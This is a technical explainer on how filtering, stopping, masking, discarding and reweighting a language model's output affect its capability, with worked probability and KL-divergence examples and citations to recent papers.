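# Filtering, stopping and reweighting a language model's output: how the strength of the intervention affects capability

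## Base models and the ways of intervening on their output

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and it reproduces what that writing contains, including abuse and misinformation. Companies and researchers who run such models therefore often intervene on the output. They cut an answer short, throw it away, forbid certain words, make some words less likely, or pass the request to a weaker model. Each of these can make the model less useful, because a rule that blocks a bad text can also block or spoil a good one. People often claim that hard stops destroy a model's usefulness while adjustable methods preserve it.

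One reason to intervene on a model's output is that the model itself can stay unchanged. A 2023 forum post, *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM*, proposed training the language model only to extrapolate text and leaving alignment (making the system act as people would want) to a smaller AI wrapped around it. The author did not know how to train the wrapper, and a commenter doubted that a small AI could judge what it was supervising.

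### How a model generates text

A language model generates text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after "The study found that," a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The software draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the text or the text reaches a length limit.

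Since every token becomes input for the ones after it, a change at one position can alter everything that follows. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before:

p(y₁, …, y_T | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × p(y_T | prompt, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

So a model defines a distribution over complete texts as well as over next tokens, and an operator can intervene on either.

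The probabilities come from pretraining. The training program hides the next token at each position in trillions of tokens of text, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its "surprise" at the actual token. Surprise is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of 0.08 gives a surprise of 2.53 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.8 gives 0.22.

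A model with only this training continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by tuning it on instructions paired with good responses, and then on human judgements of which responses are better.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Many researchers use "base model" only for a model that has had pretraining and no further training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) follows this usage but cautions that recent base models may have been trained partly on other models' output, which would make them less raw than the name suggests.

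Papers on output interventions often use "base" for whatever model the intervention starts from. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) lists Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct among its "base LLMs", although developers had already tuned both to follow instructions. Before the intervention, 76% to 86% of answers on three sets of test prompts were already harmless, so there were fairly few harmful answers to correct. A model that had only been pretrained might produce far more.

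A *pretrained model* is a language model trained only to predict text, before any tuning to follow instructions or refuse requests. An *unmodified model* is the model before an intervention is applied, whether or not it has been tuned, and it serves as the comparison.

### Five interventions on one crime novel

Suppose a writer gives a model half a chapter, in which a detective follows a suspect into a kitchen, and asks for the rest. The operator does not want gore. To keep it out, the operator needs a *scorer*, which rates how undesirable a text or partial text is. The scorer can be a word list, a classifier or a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings).

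Some scorers give grades. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its Azure AI Content Safety service defines severity level 0 as safe, level 2 as low and level 4 as medium. The low level includes material "exploring a fictional world (for example, gaming, literature)", so a restrained murder scene in a novel would probably be graded low. Partial texts are harder to grade, because a sentence that starts by mentioning a knife may turn out to be about cooking. Some methods therefore estimate the *value* of a partial text, which is the probability that the finished text will be acceptable if the unmodified model continues it.

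A **hard stop** ends generation as soon as the scorer flags the text, leaving the writer with a fragment or nothing. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, a classifier can decline a request before the first word or partway through the answer. The response then carries a refusal marker, usually with the policy area that triggered it, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* treats a refusal that the model writes itself as a standard text response, with no classifier involved. Einbinder and colleagues point out that the weakness of blocking is that it "does not determine what should be generated instead".

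**Discarding.** The model finishes the chapter, then the scorer evaluates all of it. If the scorer flags the chapter, the operator discards it and draws another. The writer receives a complete chapter that the unmodified model could have produced, but the wait grows with the share of drafts flagged. If the operator caps the number of attempts, the writer may receive nothing. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a closely related method that draws several complete responses and returns the one with the highest score.

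**Masking** sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. OpenAI's logit bias setting lets developers assign a value from −100 to 100 to each token they name, and −100 usually blocks the token. In OpenAI's example, the prompt "Once upon a" with "time" blocked produced the first line of Poe's "The Raven". The developer had to block two tokens because "time" with a space before it and "time" without one are separate tokens. In the crime novel, masking "knife" still produces a fluent chapter, but the suspect may well pick up a cleaver instead.

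Masking tokens is routine. Top-k sampling, a common setting, masks all but the k most probable tokens to keep the text coherent.

**Reweighting.** The operator raises or lowers probabilities without necessarily forbidding anything. Moderate logit bias values do this for fixed tokens. In an example from OpenAI, a recipe site wants the word "microwave" to appear. A bias of 1 often failed to produce it, 10 produced it too often, and the final choice was 5. More elaborate versions use a scorer to rate each candidate token in its context, then multiply the token's probability by a factor that depends on the score. If the operator makes knives less likely in this way, the writer still gets a full chapter, with fewer knives, and one can still appear where the plot strongly calls for it.

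**Fallback.** The operator hands the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users of the company's apps see a notice that the model has switched and an answer labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, are blocked without going to a second model. When a developer streams the output, the second model continues from the first model's partial text. The writer could get a chapter that one model starts and a weaker one finishes.

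### Strength and KL divergence

The *strength* of an intervention is the number that sets how far it may move the output from the unmodified model's output. For reweighting, the strength is λ, and λ = 0 leaves the output unchanged.

Blunt methods can also be made stronger or weaker, usually by changing a threshold on the scorer, so the line between "hard" and "adjustable" methods is not sharp. Microsoft's Windows AI tools return generated content at severity levels 0 to 3 by default, and developers can choose a stricter setting that returns only levels 0 and 1. If the murder in the kitchen scores 2, the writer sees it under the default setting but not under the stricter one.

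These dials have no common unit. A logit bias of 5, a λ of 2 and a severity limit of 1 say nothing about one another, so researchers often compare the resulting distributions instead. The standard tool is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures in nats how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With p for the unmodified model and q for the model under intervention, it is

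KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

where the sum runs over every possible outcome x. Say that at one point in the chapter only two continuations are possible: the suspect picks up a knife, with probability 0.20, or a letter, with probability 0.80. An intervention cuts the knife to 0.05, and the letter rises to 0.95. Then

KL = 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.80) = −0.069 + 0.163 = 0.094 nats

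A gentler intervention that lowered the knife's probability to 0.10 would give a divergence of 0.037 nats, and leaving the probabilities unchanged would give zero. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so swapping p and q in the first case gives 0.140 nats.

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a shift of 0.094 nats at each of 200 tokens adds up to about 19 nats over the text. Anyone comparing figures from two experiments has to check whether they are per token or per text.

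By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two distributions by at most √(KL/2), so a small KL guarantees a small change. In the knife example, this bound is 0.22 and the actual change was 0.15. A large KL does not prove damage, because if a model nearly always writes gore, its output distribution has to change a lot for it to stop. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) uses KL to measure fidelity to the original model and defines the task as finding the highest reward within a fixed limit on KL.

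*SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training, uses KL as evidence about capability. It reports that the average KL per token position between the model before and after training was high on safety prompts and very low on general ones, and concludes that general reasoning survived. That inference is reasonable for prompts like those tested, but scoring the model's answers would be a more direct test.

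### Measuring capability

A safety figure means little without a capability figure from the same setting, since a model that returns a blank page to every request never produces harmful text but is useless. A scoring guide in *Pragma-VL* (2026) gives stock refusals such as "I cannot help with that" a 0 on a scale from −2 to 2, because a refusal of this type "is safe but provides no value". Measuring both safety and capability at several intervention strengths gives a *trade-off curve*. Comparing two methods requires comparing their curves, because if each is measured at only one setting, the more cautious method will tend to look safer and the other more capable.

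Safety at least has an agreed direction. Capability has several measures in common use, and they can disagree about the same intervention.

*Prediction loss* is the average surprise on text the model has not seen, the quantity that pretraining reduces. It is sensitive and needs no human or machine judge. Because it is an average, it would barely change if an intervention ruined only the answers about poisons. It also requires a probability for every possible text, which a system that stops or switches models does not naturally provide.

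*Task accuracy* is the share of questions with a known answer that a model gets right. It depends heavily on which questions are used, as comparisons of pretrained and tuned models show, although tuning changes the model itself and not just its output. *UrBLiMP* (2025) tested judgements of Urdu grammar and found that pretrained versions of Google's Gemma 3 did significantly better than the tuned versions at three of four sizes. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested knowledge of real-world statistics and found that the tuned model's overall score equalled or beat the pretrained model's in every family. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found both patterns within one family, Qwen-3. The pretrained models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", and the tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are".

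Tuning can improve one ability and weaken another even within a single subject. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could state a probability distribution and draw samples from it. The tuned model stated distributions within 0.10 of the target, on a distance scale from 0 to 1, on all five tasks, and the pretrained model did so on three. The pretrained model was better at sampling, and the samples moved further from the target as the researchers scaled up the tuning update.

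*Share of requests completed* depends on what counts as completion. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) had a judge model grade responses to harmless instructions from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (refusal with invented violations), and counted grades 4 and 5 as over-refusal. Partial completion was graded 3, so a model that did half of every task would have an over-refusal rate of zero. Fallback to a weaker model creates a similar problem, because a request that the weaker model answers badly still counts as answered.

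*Judged helpfulness* depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The guide in *HiRoute* (2026) covers only responses already classed as safe, and reserves its top marks for specific guidance and safe alternatives. Under the guide in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), the judge must ignore safety and reward whatever most fully does what the user asked. If the crime writer wants a working poison recipe for the plot and gets a thoughtful suggestion to keep the chemistry vague, that answer would score high under the first guide and low under the second. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), on a training method from OpenAI, scores safety and helpfulness separately, but an answer can count as helpful either by doing the task or by redirecting the user to something safe, so the suggestion would score well there too.

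*Similarity to the unmodified output* measures only how much an answer changed. Einbinder and colleagues convert each answer and its unmodified counterpart into vectors that represent their meaning, then take the cosine of the angle between them, so identical texts score 1. This measure detects changes of content or style that a helpfulness judge might not penalize. But it also lowers the score for any departure from the unmodified answer, even when that answer was harmful, and a second random sample from the same model would usually score below 1. In their experiments, their method clearly beat its rivals on similarity but was mostly comparable to them on helpfulness at a given level of safety.

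## What stopping, discarding and masking do to a model's distribution

A hard stop loses whole answers, discarding wastes computing time, and masking changes which acceptable texts the model writes. The claim that hard methods destroy a model's usefulness conflates these three effects.

### Hard stops

Suppose a scorer wrongly flags each harmless token with probability f, independently of the other tokens. An answer of n tokens then reaches its end with probability

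(1 − f)ⁿ

A scorer that classifies 99.9% of harmless tokens correctly still raises one false flag per 1,000 tokens. If the operator stops an answer at the first flag, only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of harmless 1,000-token answers finish. At one false flag per 10,000 tokens, about 90% finish. For 99% to finish, the rate would have to be about one per 100,000.

Whether a text passes a filter depends as much on the text's length as on the filter's accuracy. At one false flag per 1,000 tokens, a 100-token reply passes 90% of the time and a 4,000-token report less than 2% of the time. An operator who tests a filter only on short chat replies could miss most of the damage. The same formula applies to real errors. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of errors "dense" if a long enough text almost always contains one.

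False flags are rarely independent, though, and the formula changes when they cluster. A scorer that wrongly flags one token in a surgical scene will probably flag several in a row. Only the first flag in a run does harm, because it ends the text. If flags still average one per 1,000 tokens but come in runs of ten, a run starts only once per 10,000 tokens, and about 90% of answers finish instead of 37%.

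Flags can also cluster by subject. Suppose nine in ten answers draw false flags at a rate of 1 per 10,000 tokens, and the remaining tenth, on subjects such as surgery or murder, draw them at 91 per 10,000. The average is still one per 1,000, but 81% of all 1,000-token answers survive. Variation in the flag rate between answers always raises the average survival rate, because (1 − f)ⁿ is a convex function of f. However, only about one in 9,000 of the answers on subjects such as surgery or murder gets through. The average flag rate is therefore a poor guide to how many answers a hard stop will cut off. To find that out, the operator has to count the answers with at least one flag, separately for each subject.

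Some false flags come from judging a text before it is finished. Melcer and colleagues assume that later text can't undo an error, but they note that ensuring this takes care, because a profane word can be the beginning of a harmless one and broken code can become valid a few tokens later. Their Python checker accepts "example(foo.bar" even when nothing has defined "foo", because the rest of the line might define it. If a checker flagged the undefined name immediately, a hard stop would end the program there. Discarding can avoid this problem because the scorer can be run on the finished text.

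### Discarding

Let p(y) be the probability that the unmodified model writes the text y, and let ε be the share of its texts that the scorer rejects. If the operator redraws until the scorer accepts a text, each acceptable text comes out with probability

g(y) = p(y) / (1 − ε)

and each rejected text with probability zero. This is the model's own distribution, conditioned on acceptance. All accepted texts gain by the same factor, so if the model was three times as likely to write one acceptable proof as another, it still is.

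The formula determines how far discarding moves the distribution and how many draws it takes. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Rejected texts lose ε of probability in total and accepted texts gain ε, so the distance is ε. The ratio g(y)/p(y) equals 1/(1 − ε) for every text that can still appear, so the KL divergence from the unmodified model is the logarithm of that ratio, −ln(1 − ε). Each draw is accepted with probability 1 − ε, so the expected number of draws is 1/(1 − ε).

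| Share rejected (ε) | Total variation distance | KL divergence, nats per text | Expected draws | Chance that three draws all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 1.05 | 0.01% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 100 | 97% |

When the scorer rejects 5% of drafts (ε = 0.05), the effect on capability is small whichever drafts it rejects. If 80% of the unmodified model's drafts solve a problem, the share of accepted drafts that solve it is between 79%, if every rejected draft was correct, and 84%, if every rejected draft was wrong. At ε = 0.99, only 1% of drafts are accepted, and all or none of those could solve the problem. Getting one accepted 1,000-token answer also takes about 100,000 tokens of generation on average, and there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 drafts is accepted.

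Discarding with an accurate scorer takes little extra compute when bad text is rare, but becomes impractical when the scorer rejects most outputs. Einbinder and colleagues started from tuned models whose answers were already mostly harmless, so discarding would take only about 1.2 to 1.3 draws per accepted answer. A pretrained model continuing a hateful web page could need far more.

An average rejection rate can understate the number of drafts needed. If the scorer accepts every draft for 95% of prompts and rejects 99% of drafts for the other 5%, the rejection rate averaged over prompts is about 5%. A uniform 5% rate would require about 1.05 drafts per prompt, but here the average is about 6. Most of the computing time goes to the difficult prompts.

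False flags add to ε just as real ones do. At one independent false flag per 1,000 tokens, the operator needs 2.7 draws on average for each harmless 1,000-token answer. Discarding also favours short answers, because they contain fewer tokens that the scorer could wrongly flag. The probability of a 200-token answer relative to a 1,000-token one becomes 2.2 times what it was in the unmodified model.

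Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, show that g is the closest distribution to the original, as measured by KL(q ‖ p), among all those that never produce a rejected text. They then try to make it cheaper to sample. Their method first trains the model to approximate g, then discards from the trained model. With a′ for the trained model and g′ for what comes out after discarding,

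KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) − ln(acceptance rate)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that brings a′ closer to g lowers the upper limit on both the distortion and the number of wasted drafts. However, the output no longer matches g exactly.

An operator can also use fewer draws without distorting the distribution. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) stores every beginning that has proved invalid and subtracts its probability from later draws, so the sampler never repeats an invalid beginning and the accepted texts still follow g. This helps most when a few invalid beginnings account for most of the rejections, and less when almost every path leads to an error, because there are then too many to learn.

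Melcer and colleagues tested an exact method called ASAp on lipograms, texts that avoid a given letter. They asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to do 25 small writing tasks without a particular vowel. ASAp restarts from the beginning after each error and removes the failed text from later draws. It needed 321 runs of the model for each token of output. Many answers hit the limit of 2,000 runs after a few words, and one answer that should have explained how to tie a tie contained only the words "To create". Human raters gave ASAp 1.7 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.6 for masking and 4.7 for the unmodified model, which used the forbidden letter every time. There were only four raters, and each answer had one rating, but the gap is large.

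### Masking

Masking sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Lee (2025) shows in *(G)I-DLE* that, at a single step, no other distribution that excludes those tokens is closer to the original in KL divergence. Lee presents the result as an improvement on "naive" masking, but the paper's formulas for the two are identical, so the derivation supports ordinary masking.

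*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A model writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the rule accepts only texts with exactly one 1. The acceptable texts are 001, 010 and 100. The model was equally likely to write any of them, so each should get a probability of 1/3, and discarding achieves this.

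Masking gives a different distribution. At the first digit, both 0 and 1 can still lead to an acceptable text, so the mask removes nothing and each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 1, the other digits must both be 0, so 100 gets the entire 1/2. After a 0, the texts 001 and 010 split the other half and get 1/4 each. Every output obeys the rule, but 100 is twice as common as either of the others. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) has a similar example with 17 equally likely valid strings, where masking also doesn't give each string a probability of 1/17.

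According to a formula in *AdapTrack* (2025), the probability of an acceptable text under masking is its original probability divided by the product of the shares of probability that the mask left at each step. For 100, those shares are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so its probability is 1/8 ÷ 1/4 = 1/2. For 001, they are 1, 1 and 1/2, so its probability is 1/8 ÷ 1/2 = 1/4. Masking therefore favours the texts where it intervened at the most steps. In a content filter, these are the texts that came closest to the forbidden material.

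Suppose the suspect in the crime novel picks up a letter with probability 0.80 and opens a drawer with probability 0.20. From the drawer he takes a knife 95% of the time and a cleaver 5% of the time, so the unmodified model writes a cleaver into 1% of chapters. The operator then forbids the word "knife". Discarding rejects 19% of drafts, and of the rest, 98.8% have the letter and 1.2% the cleaver. With masking, the suspect still opens the drawer just as often, because masking acts only when the model reaches the word "knife". He can then take only the cleaver, so cleavers appear in 20% of chapters, twenty times as often as without the ban.

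There is no limit to how much masking can inflate an output's probability. Melcer and colleagues consider a model that writes A or B with equal probability and then writes a second letter, with AA forbidden. If the model follows an A with B only once in 10,000 times, masking still produces AB half the time, whereas discarding would produce it about once in 10,000. Ordinary prose usually offers more ways around a forbidden word than these examples do, which should reduce the effect.

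### The exact rule

Masking can be corrected one token at a time, at least on paper. Write V for the value of a partial text, its chance of ending acceptably. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next token is v, given that the finished text will be acceptable, is

p(v | text so far) × V(text so far + v) / V(text so far)

The rule multiplies each token's probability by V, the chance that the text up to and including that token will lead to an acceptable ending, then rescales by dividing by V for the text before that token. Over a whole text, each numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving V(finished text)/V(prompt). For an acceptable text this ratio is 1/(1 − ε), where ε is the model's original chance of producing an unacceptable text. The rule therefore gives exactly the same distribution as discarding unacceptable texts and drawing again, but needs only one draw.

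In the three-digit example, a first digit of 0 leads to an acceptable text half the time and a first digit of 1 a quarter of the time. Multiplying each by the digit's original probability of 1/2 gives 1/4 and 1/8, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. After the 0, both second digits are equally likely to lead to an acceptable text, so they split the 2/3 evenly. Each acceptable text ends up with a probability of 1/3.

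*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), in which the rule is a grammar, calls V "expected future grammaticality". *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) calls it "survival probability" and proves that masking is exact at a given step if and only if V is the same for every allowed token. Masking in effect treats V as 1 for all of them. The paper also proves that the KL divergence between the masked and the exact distribution at one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the highest V to the lowest. For the first binary digit, this bound is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.06 nats, so the bound can be very loose.

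On real models, the gap between masking and the exact rule can be large. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, measured the total variation distance between the two for sets of texts small enough to list in full. They required Qwen3-8B's output to follow templates in JSON, a standard format for data that programs exchange. With templates that allowed between 3 and 24 valid texts, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. On strings of balanced brackets it reached 0.996, an extreme case because the unmodified model would produce a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. For a toy model on the same brackets, the distance was 0.42, and masking produced strings about twice as long on average as the exact rule did.

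Later experiments, which mark answers right or wrong, show how much accuracy this costs.

The exact rule is hard to use because V is hard to compute. Nie and colleagues prove that computing V exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars (the kind of rules that define most programming languages), which means there is no known fast way to do it. Kim and colleagues prove more broadly that, unless P = NP, there are some pairs of model and rule, both quick to run, whose conditioned distribution no quick token-by-token model can match.

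An operator can instead estimate V by having the model finish the text several times from each candidate token and counting the acceptable endings. On the toy brackets, eight trial endings per candidate cut the distance from 0.42 to 0.018 but took about 86 model runs per token written. Looking only one token ahead took almost no extra computation and cut the distance to 0.36, but on several JSON templates it increased the distance.

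Running the scorer less often also saves compute. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin and LeBrun (2025) avoid checking the whole vocabulary at each step. They report that the number of checks grows with the KL divergence between the unconstrained and constrained distributions, which makes the method faster for stronger models. Plain discarding scales much worse because its expected number of draws, 1/(1 − ε), equals e raised to the KL divergence, so each extra nat multiplies the draws by about 2.7.

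### Dead ends

A dead end is a partial text that violates no constraint yet but has no acceptable continuation. Its V is zero, so sampling with the exact rule never reaches one. A mask that checks only whether the next token violates a constraint can lead into a dead end, where it forbids every token and leaves no probability to rescale. The software must then abandon the text or backtrack.

Melcer and colleagues built such a case with a simulated model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability. They banned every text that starts with A except AAC. A text that starts with AB is a dead end, but the mask doesn't block it until the third letter. Their masking program backs up when it gets stuck, so every text that starts with A ends up as AAC. AAC therefore has a probability of 1/3 when it should have 1/19, and the measured KL divergence from the exact distribution was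 0.38 nats. A later section covers methods that rewind further and do better.

Near dead ends, where an acceptable continuation exists but the model would almost never choose it, are more common in prose. When Melcer and colleagues masked the letter "i" in instructions for tying a tie, the model wrote "necktube" for "necktie" and "unches" for "inches". The mask took effect only after the model had committed to a word it could not finish. Alpay and Senturk illustrate the same problem with an example in which the only acceptable texts are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "b" 40% of the time, but then continues acceptably only 1% of the time, compared with 10% after "a". With masking, 40% of outputs start with "b", compared with about 6% under the exact rule.

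A limit on length also creates dead ends. A JSON text may open any number of nested brackets without breaking a rule, but it is invalid if the tokens run out before the model closes them. Dang and colleagues set a limit of 128 tokens when they tested masking on function calls, which are requests that a model writes for other software to carry out. Even with 4 or 16 drafts running in parallel, 1% to 5% of the outputs broke the required format. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that a model can also repeat itself endlessly while obeying the rules, and that smaller models do so more often.

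Avoiding dead ends slows generation much less than avoiding distorted proportions. Dang and colleagues also masked every token after which no valid ending would fit in the remaining length. All outputs then obeyed the format, and generation was 10% slower than with no mask, compared with 8% slower for ordinary masking. When they added estimates of how *likely* a valid ending was, generation became 3 to 10 times slower.

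The low-compute fix works only when software can turn the rule into a finite-state machine, as it can for a JSON format. Rules against gore or bad medical advice can't be converted this way, so a content filter has to estimate V with a trained scorer. Some methods in later sections block a token when that estimate falls too low.

### What hardness itself costs

For any method q whose output the scorer always accepts, the KL divergence from the unmodified model splits into two parts:

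KL(q ‖ p) = −ln(1 − ε) + KL(q ‖ g)

The identity holds because g(y)/p(y) is the same constant for every accepted text. The first part, hardness, is the least that any method can move the model if it never lets a flagged text through. The second part is zero for discarding, and for masking it is the extra movement caused by lack of lookahead. In the three-digit example, hardness is 0.98 nats and lack of lookahead adds only 0.06. In the cleaver example, hardness is 0.21 nats and lack of lookahead adds 0.39, so masking moves the model nearly three times as far as the ban requires.

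False flags sit inside the first part, and they separate out in the same way. If a share b of the model's texts is bad, and the scorer rejects all of those along with a share r of the good ones, then 1 − ε = (1 − b)(1 − r), and

−ln(1 − ε) = −ln(1 − b) − ln(1 − r)

Suppose 5% of a model's text is bad, its answers are 1,000 tokens long, and the scorer makes independent false flags at a rate of one per 1,000 tokens. The ban itself shifts the model's distribution by 0.05 nats, and the false flags shift it by 1.00 nats. About 95% of the total shift therefore comes from the scorer's mistakes rather than the hardness of the ban.

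KL is a poor measure of a hard stop, because the unmodified model would almost never end a text mid-sentence. A better measure is the share of requests that end without an answer. Most of these requests go unanswered because the system stops instead of trying again. If flags vary from one draft to the next, redrawing with the same scorer would answer them after some extra draws. Redrawing doesn't help if the scorer flags every draft on a subject, and in that case the scorer is at fault unless the subject requires forbidden text.

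That last case is the only loss of usefulness that comes solely from forbidding text outright. A crime writer who wants a working poison recipe will not get one through an accurate filter that forbids such recipes, however well the filter looks ahead. With an accurate scorer, the remaining divergence from the original model is −ln(1 − b), which is small when bad text is rare. An operator can reduce it further only by letting some of the bad text through, as reweighting does at any finite strength.

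## How reweighting makes the intervention adjustable

To reweight a model's output, an operator has to decide how far the output may move in exchange for a better score. The usual way to state that exchange is as one quantity to maximize:

J(q) = E_q[s(y)] − (1/λ) × KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the unmodified model's distribution over texts and q is the distribution after the intervention. The score s(y) is higher for better texts, and E_q[s(y)] is its average over texts drawn from q. The second term penalizes differences between q and p, and a larger λ weakens that penalty.

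*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to control theory and dates its use for fine-tuning language models to 2019. Reweighting has the same objective but, unlike fine-tuning, does not change the model's parameters.

### The solution

The best q has a simple formula. Multiplying J by λ does not change which q is best, and it lets both terms go under one sum:

λJ(q) = Σ q(y) [λs(y) − ln(q(y)/p(y))] = Σ q(y) ln( p(y)e^{λs(y)} / q(y) )

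The quantity p(y)e^{λs(y)} is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all texts, and divide by it:

q_λ(y) = p(y)e^{λs(y)} / Z

Replacing p(y)e^{λs(y)} with Z × q_λ(y) in the sum gives

λJ(q) = ln Z − KL(q ‖ q_λ)

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so J is highest when q = q_λ. The operator multiplies each text's probability by e^{λ × score}, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this derivation line by line, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the unmodified model as the prior and e^{λ × score} as the evidence.

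At λ = 0 every reweighting factor is 1, so the model's probabilities are unchanged. As λ grows, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring text, even if the model originally gave it a low probability.

Only differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to every score multiplies every factor by the same amount. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as doubling λ, so the same λ can be a weak intervention with one scorer and a strong one with another. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers a political question with a slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user scores these answers 1 and 2. At λ = 1, the neutral answer rises only to 23%, which shows that a weak setting preserves the unmodified model's flaws along with its abilities. Tripling either λ or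 the gap between the scores raises the neutral answer to 69%.

### Yes/no scores

Suppose the scorer gives 1 to acceptable texts and 0 to the rest, and the unmodified model writes unacceptable texts with probability ε. After reweighting, their share is

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)e^λ)

Each unit increase in λ divides the odds of an unacceptable text by about 2.7. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of an unacceptable text goes to zero. The probabilities of all acceptable texts grow by the same factor, so the limit is exactly the distribution that discarding unacceptable texts produces.

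At finite strength, an operator can produce this distribution by keeping every acceptable draft and letting each flagged draft through with probability e^{−λ}, which is 13.5% at λ = 2.

The benefit of this leniency depends on how much of the model's output is unacceptable. If 5% of its texts are unacceptable, λ = 2 reduces that to 0.7% and moves the distribution by 0.03 nats, compared with 0.05 nats for a complete ban. Both shifts are tiny, so there is little reason to prefer the lenient version. If 99% of its texts are unacceptable, λ = 5 moves the distribution by 2.1 nats, compared with 4.6 for a ban, but 40% of the output is still unacceptable.

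Making λ very large is not the same as dropping the KL term. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that without the KL term, the objective does not depend on the unmodified model. A model that answered every prompt with the same acceptable sentence would then get a perfect score.

### Three tokens

In practice most methods reweight tokens, not whole texts. Suppose a model is choosing between three next tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each token's value is the chance that the text ends acceptably if the model writes that token and then continues without intervention. The values here are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. Reweighting multiplies each probability by e^{λ × value}. At λ = 2 the factors are 1.49, 4.06 and 6.05, which give 0.90, 1.22 and 0.60 before rescaling. The table shows the results for several strengths and for the exact rule, which multiplies each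 probability by the value itself.

| Setting | A | B | C | Mean value | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| λ = 2 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| λ = 5 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| λ = 10 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.36 |
| λ → ∞ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

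The gain in mean value per nat falls quickly as λ increases. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 2 raises the mean value by 0.16 for 0.16 nats, or about 1.0 per nat. Going from 2 to 10 raises it by 0.26 for another 1.20 nats, or about 0.22 per nat. Going from 10 to infinity raises it by 0.06 per nat.

This pattern holds for any scores. As λ increases, the mean score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores under the current distribution, and the KL divergence rises at λ times that variance. A small increase in divergence therefore raises the mean score by 1/λ per nat, which is 0.5 at λ = 2 and 0.1 at λ = 10. Near the unmodified model, the score rises with very little divergence, but each further gain of the same size requires more. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which the score rose with the square root of the KL divergence, and a proof that it cannot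 rise faster. The example roughly fits this, since from λ = 2 to λ = 5 the divergence grows 4.5 times and the gain in mean value about doubles.

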